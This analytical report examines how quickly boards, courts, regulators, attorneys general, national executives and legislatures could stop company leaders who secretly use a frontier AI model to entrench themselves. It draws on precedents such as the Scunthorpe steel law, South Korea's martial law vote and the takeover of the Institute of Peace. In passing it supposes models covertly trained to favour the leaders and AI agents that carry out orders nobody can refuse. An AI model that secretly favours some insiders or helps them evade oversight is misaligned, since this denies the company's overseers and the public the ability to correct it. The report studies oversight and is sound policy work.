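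Britain's Parliament has acted against a single company in one day. In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which are very hard to restart once they cool. The government recalled Parliament from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April. By that evening, both houses had passed a law letting ministers direct how steelmakers used their plant, and take it over if a company refused.

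A law like that is close to what the engineer needs. If a legislature matched the British pace after the warning on day 67, ministers could control the company's models by day 68 or 69. At the pace of the bank rescue, the president would sign the law on day 80, five days after the executives finished.

All three laws followed a public shock, or at least a public deadline, so legislators didn't need convincing that the attacks had happened or that the furnaces would go cold. Officials also had text to work from. The Justice Department had wanted some of the Patriot Act's powers for years, and in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury staff had written a contingency plan for rescuing banks.

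Agreement among political leaders also mattered, though it wasn't always enough. In 2008 the president, the leaders of both parties in Congress and both main presidential candidates supported a bank rescue, but the House still rejected the first bill. A British government with a large majority can usually count on the Commons, whereas an American bill needs the support of both chambers and the president, any of whom may be friendly to the accused executives.

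The engineer has one employee's account, which the company denies, no draft law, and no reason to expect the parties to agree. Congress also could not pass a law punishing the executives by name, because the Constitution forbids legislatures from punishing people without a trial. It would have to write a general rule, and legislators make mistakes when they write general rules in a hurry. The Patriot Act made it easier for the FBI to demand records without a judge's approval, and in 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had misused that power.

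### Seoul, 3 and 4 December 2024

South Korea's National Assembly stopped President Yoon Suk Yeol in one night without passing a law. He had declared martial law, the country's first in 45 years, and sent troops to the Assembly. The table draws on *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* by Won (2024), a Korean constitutional scholar, and on the timelines in Newsday (2024) and The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2024). The three sources mostly agree to within a couple of minutes.

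| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 11 p.m. | Police block the Assembly, and some members climb the walls to get in |
| 11:25 p.m. | Yoon's side appoints a martial law commander, whose decree soon bans all political activity |
| About midnight | More than 200 soldiers arrive by helicopter. More than 150 members have reached the Assembly |
| 12:24 to 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the building, where staff have barricaded the doors and corridors |
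| 12:35 a.m. | The speaker opens the session |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present, out of 300, vote to lift martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet formally lifts it |

The vote came two hours and 33 minutes after the declaration. Soldiers began leaving soon afterwards, before Yoon had accepted the result.

The members could act that quickly because Article 77 of the constitution already required the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members asked for it. They only had to vote on whether to end a single public act. They did not have to draft anything or hear witnesses, and they did not have to establish what Yoon had done because he had declared martial law on television.

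Members also had to be in the room to vote. They climbed fences, while aides and Assembly officials piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. The staff held the soldiers off for 16 to 37 minutes before the vote, depending on which account of the break-in is right. The troops' commander, Kwak Jong-keun of the Army Special Warfare Command, also helped. He testified a week later that Yoon had told him to have the members dragged out, and that he had not carried out the order (Michigan Public, 2024).

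A legal power without that support can fail. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law.

The Assembly was far less successful against the part of the plan that Yoon kept secret. Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* reports that a special counsel concluded preparations had begun by October 2023, more than a year before the declaration. The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024) notes that Kim Min-seok, an opposition member, had warned in August 2024 that martial law was possible. His suspicion was correct, but the Assembly had nothing to vote on at that point.

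The difference in speed is especially clear in one part of the preparation. Prosecutors said Yoon ordered drones into North Korea around October 2024 to provoke a confrontation that would justify martial law. They charged him about 13 months later, in November 2025. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports the appeal ruling in that case, on 4 December 2026. He had already received a life sentence for insurrection in February.

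### What the engineer's case would lack

Executives who secretly use a model to entrench themselves make no public declaration, so legislators don't know when to meet. If the engineer tells them, they still have to find out whether the story is true, which the Korean legislators did not have to do.

No American legislature has an equivalent of Article 77 for AI companies either, so none could end a specific misuse with one vote. Legislators would have to decide what to forbid, for whom and for how long, and the executives' lawyers would contest each decision. Many state legislatures are also out of session for much of the year. Texas, for example, holds a regular session of only 140 days every two years.

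Legislators could easily get into the chamber, since a company has no soldiers to keep them out. But in this case, the administrators who can cut off the executives' access to the model need to be present. The Korean vote worked partly because an officer did not carry out an order and office staff were willing to block a corridor. If AI agents did the equivalent jobs at a developer, there might be nobody who could refuse or delay an order.

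### Hearings, subpoenas and publicity

Legislators can question a company's leaders much sooner than they can pass a law. Korean commanders were testifying a week after martial law was declared. The press reported on 17 March 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, and Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the US Senate on 10 April, 24 days later. Congressional committees normally give a week's notice of a hearing, though they can shorten it for good cause. If the executives agreed to come, a hearing called on day 67 could therefore take place on day 74, a day before they finish.

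They might also lie. At a confirmation hearing on 2 September 2024, members pressed South Korea's incoming defence minister about martial law, and he said such talk was "out of date". They had no documents to test his answer. He has since been convicted over the drone operation, and The Korea Times' *Defense minister faces treason charges for proposing declaration of martial law* (2024) reported allegations that he had spent his three months in office plotting to impose martial law.

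A committee chair can often issue a subpoena for documents within a day, though an individual legislator in the minority usually can't issue one. Making an unwilling company obey takes far longer. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex. He refused to hand over many of the records, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court. In August, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to comply.

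Publicity is the quickest tool. A member of Congress can read the engineer's statement aloud in the chamber the same day, and the Constitution protects the member from being sued for it. The directors, the cloud provider and the company's own staff would hear the accusation at once, and some of them have powers that Congress lacks. In January 2017, 15 months after the subpoena, Backpage closed its adult section just before a Senate hearing about it.

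But publicity also warns the executives, and if the engineer has misunderstood what happened, innocent people may have no legal remedy for the damage to their reputations. A careful legislator would probably want to check the story first, or pass it privately to a director or an attorney general who could apply for an order before the executives knew. The engineer would need legal advice before going to a legislator, since legislators are not named in SB 53's list of protected recipients, although Congress might count as a federal authority.

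### Powers written in advance

The safeguard that South Korean legislators used in 2024 dates from the country's 1987 constitution. The American aviation regulator's emergency orders and the seizure of failing banks also rest on statutes that legislators wrote long before officials used them in a crisis. Legislators did the slow work of deciding who could act, on what evidence and with what right of appeal before those decisions were urgent.

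A crisis gives legislators a reason to do that work, but it fades quickly. Sixteen days after Yoon's declaration, a member introduced a bill to bar troops and police from the Assembly without the speaker's approval. The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop* (2025) dates the bill's passage to 3 July 2025, 196 days after its introduction. The bill also forbids anyone from obstructing members as they enter, according to BBC's *South Korea revises martial law rules after political crisis* (2025). A stronger proposal would have amended the constitution so that martial law lapsed unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. Reuters' *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* (2026) reports that the speaker abandoned the vote in May 2026 after Yoon's former party filibustered it.

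From January 2027, New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state, even internally, without a current disclosure statement. A private company's statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. This is the nearest thing in American law to a permit for internal use, but the developer renews the statement by filing it, and the law has no provision for an official to withdraw it because the company's leaders are misusing a model. A developer that fails to keep its statement current faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

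Legislators would have to pass another law to turn a filing like this into a permit that an official could suspend. Bills now before Congress include powers to block dangerous models, but those bills would also have to become law. If legislators introduced such a bill in January 2027 and it took as long as SB 53 did, it would take effect around the end of that year.

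## What if the leaders disobey the order or have already changed the facts?

Suppose a Delaware judge signs the director's stopgap order on day 71, when the executives need four more days. The executives might ignore it or persuade a higher court to suspend it, and they may already have done things that nobody can reverse.

### Contempt, fines and receivers

Courts usually respond to disobedience with civil contempt. The judge finds that someone has broken an order and sets a penalty, normally a daily fine but sometimes jail, that ends when they comply. The procedure is short because the aim is compliance, not punishment. Beres explains in the Indiana Law Journal that the accused has a right to notice and a hearing before the judge who issued the order, but not to a trial.

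A judge who already knows the case can therefore act within days. Lawfare (2026) describes a 90-minute hearing in Minnesota in February 2026, after which the judge fined a government lawyer $500 for each day of further non-compliance. The contempt ended without anyone paying the fine. Larger fines work on larger companies. In 2023, Twitter missed a 27 January deadline to hand over data under a search warrant. On 7 February, a federal judge gave it until that evening to comply or face a fine that would start at $50,000 and double every day. Twitter finished complying on 9 February and owed $350,000. After two weeks, it would have owed more than $800 million.

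Other judges are far more patient. In a case from the Pennsylvania courts (2026), a judge gave a company an order in July 2023, held it in contempt 13 months later, and set a fine of $100 a day, but suspended the fine to give the company time to comply. The two sides were due back in court in August 2025. In a consumer-protection case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia (2026) held the defendant, Nexus Services, in contempt and entered judgment against it in May 2023, after years of disobedience. The court held Nexus in contempt again in March 2026, over a sale of its assets to another company.

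Even the fastest of these timetables might be too slow for the engineer. If the executives kept using the model and the director found out on day 73, the judge might hear both sides on day 74 and start a fine on day 75, just as the executives finished. The director would also have to prove the disobedience, which could be as hard to detect as the original misconduct.

Contempt may deter the people around the executives more than the executives themselves. *Chancery imposes contempt penalties for non compliance with injunction* (Delaware Litigation, 2026) reports a June 2026 decision confirming that a judgment against a corporation binds its directors, officers and employees. Rule 65 extends a federal injunction to anyone who knows about it and actively helps a party to break it. An administrator who kept the executives' access open after reading the order would personally risk contempt, probably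 for much less reward than the executives expected.

If a judge doesn't trust the people in charge to obey, the judge can appoint a receiver for the company or some of its property, much as regulators do when a bank fails. In fraud cases, this can happen almost immediately. In February 2009, the SEC sued Stanford Financial, which had run an enormous Ponzi scheme, and a federal judge put a receiver in charge of the company within about a day.

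Delaware also uses custodians, who can run a solvent company when its owners or directors are deadlocked. Appointing one usually takes longer. One of the two feuding owners of TransPerfect, a translation company, sued in May 2014. In August 2015, after a trial, the court decided to appoint a custodian to sell the company.

A judge in the engineer's case might be able to appoint someone whose only job is to hold the credentials for the most capable models. That would be less drastic than replacing the management, but it would be unusual. The appointee would need help from engineers who knew which credentials existed. Even a receiver with full legal authority on the first day might easily need another week to gain working control.

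### Orders that a higher court suspends

Executives who lose can ask for a stay, which suspends the order during an appeal. Until they get one, they must obey the order, even if they think the judge misread the law. An appeals court can also grant an administrative stay, which briefly suspends the order while the judges consider the request and does not depend on who is likely to win.

Two disputes in Washington in 2026 had opposite outcomes. In one, a judge ordered officials to remove President Trump's name from the Kennedy Center's title by 12 June. The officials asked for a stay at 3:46 p.m. that day, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused an administrative stay the same day, and the officials complied with the judge's order.

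The other dispute was about the White House ballroom, which the Trump administration has kept building even though the project's opponents won in two courts. A judge blocked construction in April, but the appeals court suspended the injunction within days, on 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Order Blocking White House Ballroom Construction Put on Hold* (2026). Treisman's *Another court blocks White House ballroom work, teeing up a Supreme Court* (2026) reports that work went on all summer. On 7 August the appeals court ruled that the project needed approval from Congress, but it gave the administration two weeks before the halt took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court later suspended the injunction again, with four justices dissenting.

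A stay of even four days could decide the engineer's case. The executives could most easily get one against an order shutting down the whole model, because they could point to heavy losses for customers and the company. They would struggle to explain why keeping records, or leaving the bylaws alone for two weeks, would seriously harm them. Another advantage of a short federal TRO is that the losing side normally can't appeal it.

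### The takeover of the United States Institute of Peace

In March 2025, the Trump administration took control of the United States Institute of Peace in three days, and a court ruled against the administration two months later. Congress had created the Institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation for research and training in peacemaking. Its statute let the president remove a board member only for serious failings, if eight voting members recommended it, or if four congressional committees agreed. On 19 February 2025, Trump ordered the Institute to cut back to the minimum required by law.

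According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (Judge Beryl Howell, 2025), a White House official dismissed the Institute's appointed board members by email on Friday 14 March. The three remaining members, who held their seats because of their government jobs, replaced the Institute's president, George Moose, with Kenneth Jackson. Staff from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, tried twice to enter the headquarters, the second time with FBI agents, and failed both times.

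Over the weekend a federal prosecutor threatened to investigate anyone who obstructed access to the computer systems. The Institute suspended its contract with its security firm, fearing that officials would pressure the guards. Four guards arrived on Monday anyway, after DOGE threatened the firm's government contracts. Their badges no longer worked, but a fifth guard had a physical key that the Institute had not recovered. Moose called the police to report trespassers. The police let Jackson and the DOGE staff in and escorted Moose out.

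The next table combines Howell's opinion with the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | What a court could no longer fully restore |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 17 March | The administration dismisses the board, replaces the president and enters the building | Very little. The posts and the building could still be returned |
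| 19 March | Howell refuses a TRO. DOGE gets into the computer systems with help from IT staff | The secrecy of anything DOGE had read, and any records it had destroyed, as the Institute alleged |
| 28 March | The new leaders dismiss nearly all the remaining staff | Staff who found other jobs, and interrupted work abroad |
| 29 March | The new leaders transfer the building to another federal agency without payment | The chance to prevent the transfer, though a court could still reverse it |
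| 19 May | Howell rules the takeover unlawful and the transfers void | Two months of work, and some of the Institute's reputation for independence |
| 27 June | The appeals court suspends the ruling | More time, while the administration stays in control |

Howell held a hearing the day after the Institute sued, but the case depended on whether the Institute belonged to the executive branch. No court had answered that question, and neither side had analysed it properly overnight. She called the alleged destruction of records and the officials' conduct "deeply troubling" but refused the TRO. After two months of argument, she ruled for the Institute.

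On 31 March, the Institute's lawyers asked Howell to stop the transfer of its property. She heard them the next morning, three days after the building changed hands, and said there was no longer a proposed transfer to stop. She also declined to freeze the endowment of more than $20 million, partly because the lawyers accepted that she could decide the case without a freeze. Bouchard had reasoned similarly about CBS's bylaw.

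Howell ruled 66 days after the dismissals, and the appeals court suspended her ruling 39 days later. By the time she ruled, the institute, which had employed more than 400 people, had four or five left at its headquarters. Her order declared the board dismissals and the property transfers void, but it could not restore expertise that had taken years to build.

The administration may have acted lawfully. The appeals court thought the administration was likely to win, and according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, the Supreme Court has since decided that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The appeal was due for argument in November 2026, and no decision was apparent by early December. But nobody knew the answer in March 2025, and whoever held the building could change the Institute before the courts decided who was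 right.

Judges most readily block changes that would be hard to undo, as a later dispute over the same building shows. The administration bolted Trump's name to the front in December 2025. Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the appeals court forbade the administration to carve the name into the stone until the court had decided the case, although the government had said it had no current plans to do so. The bolted letters could stay, since they can be removed later.

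A company's executives would not have the FBI's help or a novel constitutional argument, and a Delaware judge could probably determine who the lawful directors were much sooner. But their staff might respond to threats as the guards did, and an administrator's account that nobody remembered to close would be the equivalent of the key.

### What a judge could put back at an AI developer

| Change | Could a court undo it? |
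|---|---|
| Appointments and dismissals of directors | Yes, by declaring them void |
| Bylaws and new shares | Usually, though it is harder if an innocent buyer now owns the shares |
| Access rights | Yes, but not what someone did with the access |
| Departed staff | It can sometimes order the company to offer their jobs back, but can't make them return |
| Deleted records | Only if a backup exists |
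| Altered training | Perhaps, if engineers have an earlier version and know when the change happened |
| Copied model weights | It can order people to delete copies, but can't be sure that none remain |

A reversible change can lead to others that are harder to undo. The dismissal of the Institute's board was easy to reverse on paper, but it allowed a new president to dismiss the staff and give away the building.

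Copied weights are the hardest case because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Running a copy of a frontier model at full scale still takes a lot of computing power, which limits where the executives could do it. If the executives delete records, a judge can sometimes assume that the records would have hurt their case, which helps the director win the lawsuit but doesn't reveal what the executives did.

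Altered training may be impossible to assess in the time available. If the executives had trained the model to secretly favour them, engineers could return to an earlier version, though they would lose the work done since. But they would first have to suspect the change. If they didn't, a court that restored the old board might give it control of a model that still favoured the executives.

### Who could carry out the stop

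If the executives refuse to obey, somebody else has to cut off their access.

| Who | What they would need | How fast they could act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with access | A valid board instruction or a copy of the court order | Minutes to hours | They may fear the executives or doubt the document |
| Cloud or data-centre supplier | An order that covers it, or a right to suspend service under its contract | Hours to two days for a whole account | It may not be able to single out the executives' use |
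| Bank | A freezing order, or rival claims to control the account | Usually the same day | The model keeps running until unpaid bills matter |
| Police or marshals | A warrant, or an order telling them to enforce the judgment | Hours to several days | They need someone to show them what to disconnect |

These times are estimates, and they start when the instruction arrives. Engineers are the best option because they can remove a few accounts without disrupting anyone else's work. The engineers would need to know that the order was genuine and what it forbade, so the director's lawyers should name the accounts and systems in the order if they can. If AI agents manage access, the order has to reach the people whose instructions those agents follow, because a judge can't hold an AI agent in contempt.

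Suppliers can be almost as fast when the problem is public. On Saturday 9 January 2021, Amazon told Parler, a social network with many violent posts, that it would stop hosting the site, and it did so late on Sunday. Amazon relied on its contract and needed no court order. Parler sued, but on 21 January a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service.

Suppliers need longer when they have to work out what a customer is doing. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services seven weeks later, after an investigation that relied on its own business records, not the customer's data. A court order that specified exactly what to switch off would spare a supplier most of that work. A developer that owned its data centres might have no outside supplier able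 to shut off its services.

Banks would matter more in a long standoff than in the last four days of a plan. Police could enter a building quickly, but relying on them to decide who is in charge is risky. At the Institute, the police Moose had called removed him instead. A director should therefore have a judge's order before asking officers to remove anybody.

### Would a large company really defy a court?

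Many lawyers would find most of this far-fetched, because large companies nearly always obey court orders in the end. They have good reasons to. Lenders and cloud providers commonly reserve the right to drop a customer that breaks the law, reputable lawyers won't help a client defy a judge, and most employees don't want to risk jail. Twitter gave in after two days of escalating fines. The persistent offender in Virginia was much smaller than any frontier developer.

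Slow or partial obedience is more likely than open defiance. In September 2021, a judge ordered Apple to let app developers tell customers about ways to pay outside its App Store. Appeals delayed the order until January 2024. Apple then allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases made through them, and in April 2025 the judge held it in contempt for wilfully violating the order. Apple had never announced that it would disobey, but it interpreted the order in a way that preserved most of its income, and the contempt finding came more than three and a half years after the order.

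Government agencies behave similarly. According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that an order is often only the start of "a long and delicate negotiation between the judge and the agency".

The executives need only four days, so they would not have to defy anyone openly. They could ask the judge to clarify which uses of the model the order covered and continue those it did not clearly prohibit. A precise order would make this harder.

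The argument that companies obey orders assumes that they depend on other people. It is strongest where a developer rents its computers, needs new investment and employs thousands of people who can read the order for themselves. There, even if the executives ignored the order on day 71, it would probably end most of the help they were getting. It would do much less against a small group that already had its own copy of the model and enough computing power to run it.

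## How do the response times compare in worked cases?

Other plans could be much shorter or longer than the executives' 75-day plan. Leaders who already hold most of the votes might need three days, while leaders who have to alter a model's training might need half a year. The same recipient could therefore respond in ample time to one plan but far too late to another.

### Response times on one scale

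| Recipient | Legal minimum | Fastest documented case | Usual duration | Stop or only ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Hours to two days, depending on the bylaws | About 1 day from signatures to dismissal, OpenAI (2023) | 51 days between meetings, on average, at S&P 500 companies | Stop, if staff obey |
| Courts | Same day, without notice | 2 days to a stopgap order, CBS (2018) | Weeks for a preliminary injunction, up to about 90 days for a section 225 trial | Stop, once somebody sues |
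| Securities and consumer regulators | Same day, with a judge's order | 2 days to an asset freeze, Heinz options (2013) | 22.8 months to a first SEC action | Mostly ask. A judge orders the stop |
| State attorneys general | 5 days' notice for a fraud application in New York | 2 days to a cease-and-desist letter, xAI (2026) | Months | Mostly ask. A judge orders the stop |
| AI regulators | No fixed minimum for the European Commission's interim measures | No known order yet | No record yet | The Commission can order a stop, but perhaps not for internal models. California can only ask |
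| National executive | Same day, where a statute allows it | 1 day from Anthropic's refusal to the ban on buying from it (2026) | No typical figure | Stop, where a statute fits |
| Legislature | 1 day | 1 day, British Steel (2025) | 8 months to more than 3 years | Only ask, until it passes a law |

Every recipient with a fastest case listed acted within two days in that case, but responses usually take weeks to years. The gap is especially wide at the SEC. The agency's *Selected Division of Enforcement Accomplishments* (2020) gives several cases as examples of a faster pace. In the quickest, the SEC charged Tesla's chief executive seven weeks after a misleading tweet, which is about 25 times as long as the Heinz freeze took. It charged Luckin Coffee less than nine months after the company's conduct came to light, and Nissan within ten months of opening an investigation.

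Emergency cases are rare, according to the law firm page *How Long Does an SEC Investigation Take?*, though the SEC halted 18 suspected frauds involving digital assets between December 2016 and December 2020. The usual duration also describes only the cases the SEC chooses to bring. It brought 60 actions from April to June 2026, about 58 percent below the average for the same months in fiscal 2018 to 2025, according to the consultancy Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026).

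### Three plans and one set of assumptions

In the control rewrite, leaders who hold most of the votes change the bylaws and replace hostile directors within 72 hours. Delaware Code's *§ 228. Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) normally lets them do so by written consent.

In the 30-day misuse case, leaders restrict a powerful internal model to themselves and use it to put themselves beyond lawful correction by day 30. In the six-month preparation case, they secretly train models to favour them and finish on day 180. The lengths of the three cases fit rough estimates of how long it takes to gain control of a company (two days to three months) and of its models (one week to six months).

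The comparison assumes that an insider understands the problem after 13 days and reports it 7 days later, on day 20, without any documents. It also assumes that every recipient treats the warning as urgent, has a legal basis for acting and rules against the leaders. These last three assumptions are generous, especially for the national executive, because no American statute clearly lets it halt a company's internal model.

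Verification takes the board, the attorney general and the national executive three weeks, about as long as a company often gets to answer a subpoena. Before going to court, a shareholder demands records, waits seven days for the company's answer and spends two more days preparing the case. The federal agency is assumed to need seven weeks, as the SEC did for the tweet, though this misconduct, unlike the tweet, is hidden.

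The board then needs two days' notice of a meeting. The court rules in three days, as in the CBS case. The attorney general gives the five days' notice that New York requires, and the judge rules at the hearing. The agency's commissioners take a day to vote, and a judge takes two more. The national executive decides in a day. Enforcement takes one day in each case.

| Recipient | Detection | Reporting | Verification | Decision | Enforcement | Day of the stop |
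|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 13 | 7 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Delaware court | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Attorney general | 13 | 7 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 47 |
| Federal agency | 13 | 7 | 49 | 3 | 1 | 73 |
| National executive | 13 | 7 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

The sums are the same for all three plans, so only the leaders' finishing day changes the margins.

| Recipient | Control rewrite (day 3) | 30-day misuse (day 30) | Six-month preparation (day 180) |
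|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 41 days late | 14 days late | 136 days early |
| Delaware court | 30 days late | 3 days late | 147 days early |
| Attorney general | 44 days late | 17 days late | 133 days early |
| Federal agency | 70 days late | 43 days late | 107 days early |
| National executive | 40 days late | 13 days late | 137 days early |

### The control rewrite

The leaders finish on day 3, 17 days before anyone hears about the plan. An earlier warning alone would not change the result. If the insider reported at the end of day 1 and brought documents that cut verification to two days, the national executive would act on day 5, the board on day 6, the court and the federal agency on day 7, and the attorney general on day 9. A director with a lawsuit ready to file on day 1 might get a stopgap order on day 3, the same day the leaders finish.

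But a late response does less damage here than in the other plans, because a judge can cancel a bylaw or reinstate a director weeks afterwards. In the CBS case, the Delaware Court of Chancery noted that even the controlling shareholder's lawyers accepted section 225 would be available if she removed directors improperly.

A ruling against the leaders is less certain. The same opinion cites a 1985 case, *Frantz*, in which Delaware's Supreme Court accepted bylaw changes that a majority shareholder had made to protect its control. It also cites a 2004 decision that stopped the newspaper owner Conrad Black from undoing a sale process he had agreed to. A judge might therefore be more willing to restrain leaders who had promised the company independent oversight than leaders who had made no such promise.

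Shareholders hoping to replace the directors at the next annual meeting might wait much longer. If the company sets no date for the meeting, the Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery order one only after 13 months.

### The 30-day misuse

No recipient stops the 30-day misuse in time, but most come close enough that changing one assumption would let them do so. The next table shows the results of changing each assumption while holding the others fixed.

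| Recipient | Original assumptions | Insider reports on day 1 | Documents available | Most directors loyal to the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 14 days late | 5 days early | 5 days early | Never acts |
| Delaware court | 3 days late | 16 days early | 4 days early | 3 days late |
| Attorney general | 17 days late | 2 days early | 2 days early | 17 days late |
| Federal agency | 43 days late | 24 days late | 4 days early | 43 days late |
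| National executive | 13 days late | 6 days early | 6 days early | 13 days late |

Documents change the result most, because they let all five recipients respond ahead of the leaders. An earlier report does this for every recipient except the federal agency. The board, the attorney general and the national executive each gain 19 days from either change, but the two gains are equal only because of the numbers chosen. If verification without documents took six weeks instead of three, these recipients would gain 40 days from documents and still 19 from an earlier report.

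The court gains more from an earlier report because its verification time is already the shortest, partly since a judge weighs the evidence the parties bring and does not have to investigate. The comparison understates how much documents would help in court, where they could determine whether the applicant wins as well as when the judge rules.

Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI gives some support to the idea that two days is enough to check documents and prepare a case. The state filed the request on 28 September 2026 and cited an Axios article published two days earlier, according to Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026). But Florida had sued in June, so its lawyers were adding the article to an existing case.

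The sums also leave out delays such as the Florida case's time in federal court. The case was there by 13 July, as Breckenridge reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), and stayed until mid-September. A similar two-month delay would move the attorney general's stop to about day 107, which is far too late for the 30-day misuse but still 73 days before the six-month preparation ends.

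A board majority loyal to the company's leaders is the most serious obstacle any single recipient faces, because speed doesn't help when directors don't want to act. The remaining directors can't act for the board on their own, as the Delaware courts held in the Farley case.

The loyal directors matter less for the other recipients. They might even help a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf, because their loyalty would make it easier to show that asking the board to sue was futile. But they could also have the company resist the demand for records. If that dispute took 60 days instead of 7, the court would not order a stop until day 86, 56 days after the leaders finished.

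Faster decisions would help very little. If the company's bylaws required only 24 hours' notice of a board meeting, as DLA Piper recommends, the board would act on day 43 instead of day 44. Even a board that decided instantly would be 12 days late.

### The six-month preparation

All five recipients appear able to act months before the six-month preparation ends. A board that spent three weeks checking and then waited 51 days for its next regular meeting would still act on day 93. The federal agency acts in time only because the calculation assumes unusual urgency. At the SEC's usual 22.8 months, the case would reach a judge around day 714, more than 500 days too late.

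The comfortable margins also depend on the insider understanding the plan within 13 days, which is optimistic. Two to eight months is a more reasonable guess. If it takes five months, the middle of that range, and reporting still takes a week, the warning arrives on day 157.

| Recipient | No documents | Documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 1 day late | 18 days early |
| Delaware court | 10 days early | 17 days early |
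| Attorney general | 4 days late | 15 days early |
| Federal agency | 30 days late | 17 days early |
| National executive | Same day, so too late | 19 days early |

Only the court now succeeds without documents, so the detection lag has removed almost all the advantage of facing a slow plan. Documents are again enough for every recipient to succeed. If the lag were eight months, no recipient could succeed even with documents, because the leaders would finish two months before the insider understood what they were doing.

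Verification might be harder here than in the other plans. The useful evidence would include training records and earlier versions of the model, and engineers might need months to establish that a change favours the leaders. The board could still stop this plan in time if either detection or verification were slow, but not if both were. If the board's check took 90 days, a warning on day 20 would lead to a stop on day 113, with 67 days to spare. A warning on day 157 would lead to a stop on day 250, which is 70 days late.

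### How far to trust the margins

These sums use selected fast cases, and some of the applicants in those cases, including CBS, lost. The sums give the time to a stop if every stage goes well. They don't measure how likely that is, and a recipient with a margin of 5 days might be less likely to succeed than one with a margin of 2. They also assume that everyone obeys the order and that no higher court suspends it.

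Stages can overlap, so small margins are unreliable. In the 30-day misuse, the shareholder's lawyers could prepare the case while waiting for the records, and the judge could sign a stopgap order after two days. The court would then finish on day 30 instead of day 33, the same day as the leaders. A three-day difference is therefore too small to show that a court would be late. It is much harder to explain the federal agency's 43 days this way.

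Leaders can also speed up their plans when they learn of a challenge. Redstone rewrote CBS's bylaws after the directors sued, and a demand for records could similarly alert the leaders in the 30-day misuse. Suppose they learned of the warning on day 20 and finished by day 25. Even with documents available, only the national executive would act before they finished, on day 24. The board would act on day 25, and the court, the federal agency and the attorney general would act later. A recipient that investigates without alerting the leaders may therefore do better than a faster one that alerts them.

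The finishing days are the least reliable numbers because they depend on estimates of what models like those of late 2026 would let leaders do. The covert training, for example, may well take longer than six months. If it took a year, a board that learned of it on day 157 and had no documents would finish 184 days before the training did, instead of one day after.

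## What would bring the response down to days?

Access to documents affected the results of the worked cases more than anything else, because a recipient who had them could check the warning in two days instead of several weeks. The simplest way to provide that access quickly is to have someone the executives do not control already reading the company's records when the engineer raises the warning. Two developers promised something close to this in September 2026.

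### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but the point also applies to the engineer's case, since the executives' model might never reach a pre-release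 test.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive this access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An engineer there could raise a concern with a METR employee in person, who might be able to open the relevant records the same day.

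METR exists to assess models and safety practices, not the conduct of a company's leaders. It would have the clearest reason to investigate executives who kept a model to themselves if a written company rule forbade it. An evaluator could then report the violation without having to prove a motive.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove confidential details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

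The evaluators have been willing to disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after that date, which may be fine for a risk assessment. But an evaluator who found the executives' plan would need permission to tell a director or an attorney general within hours, before anyone negotiated redactions.

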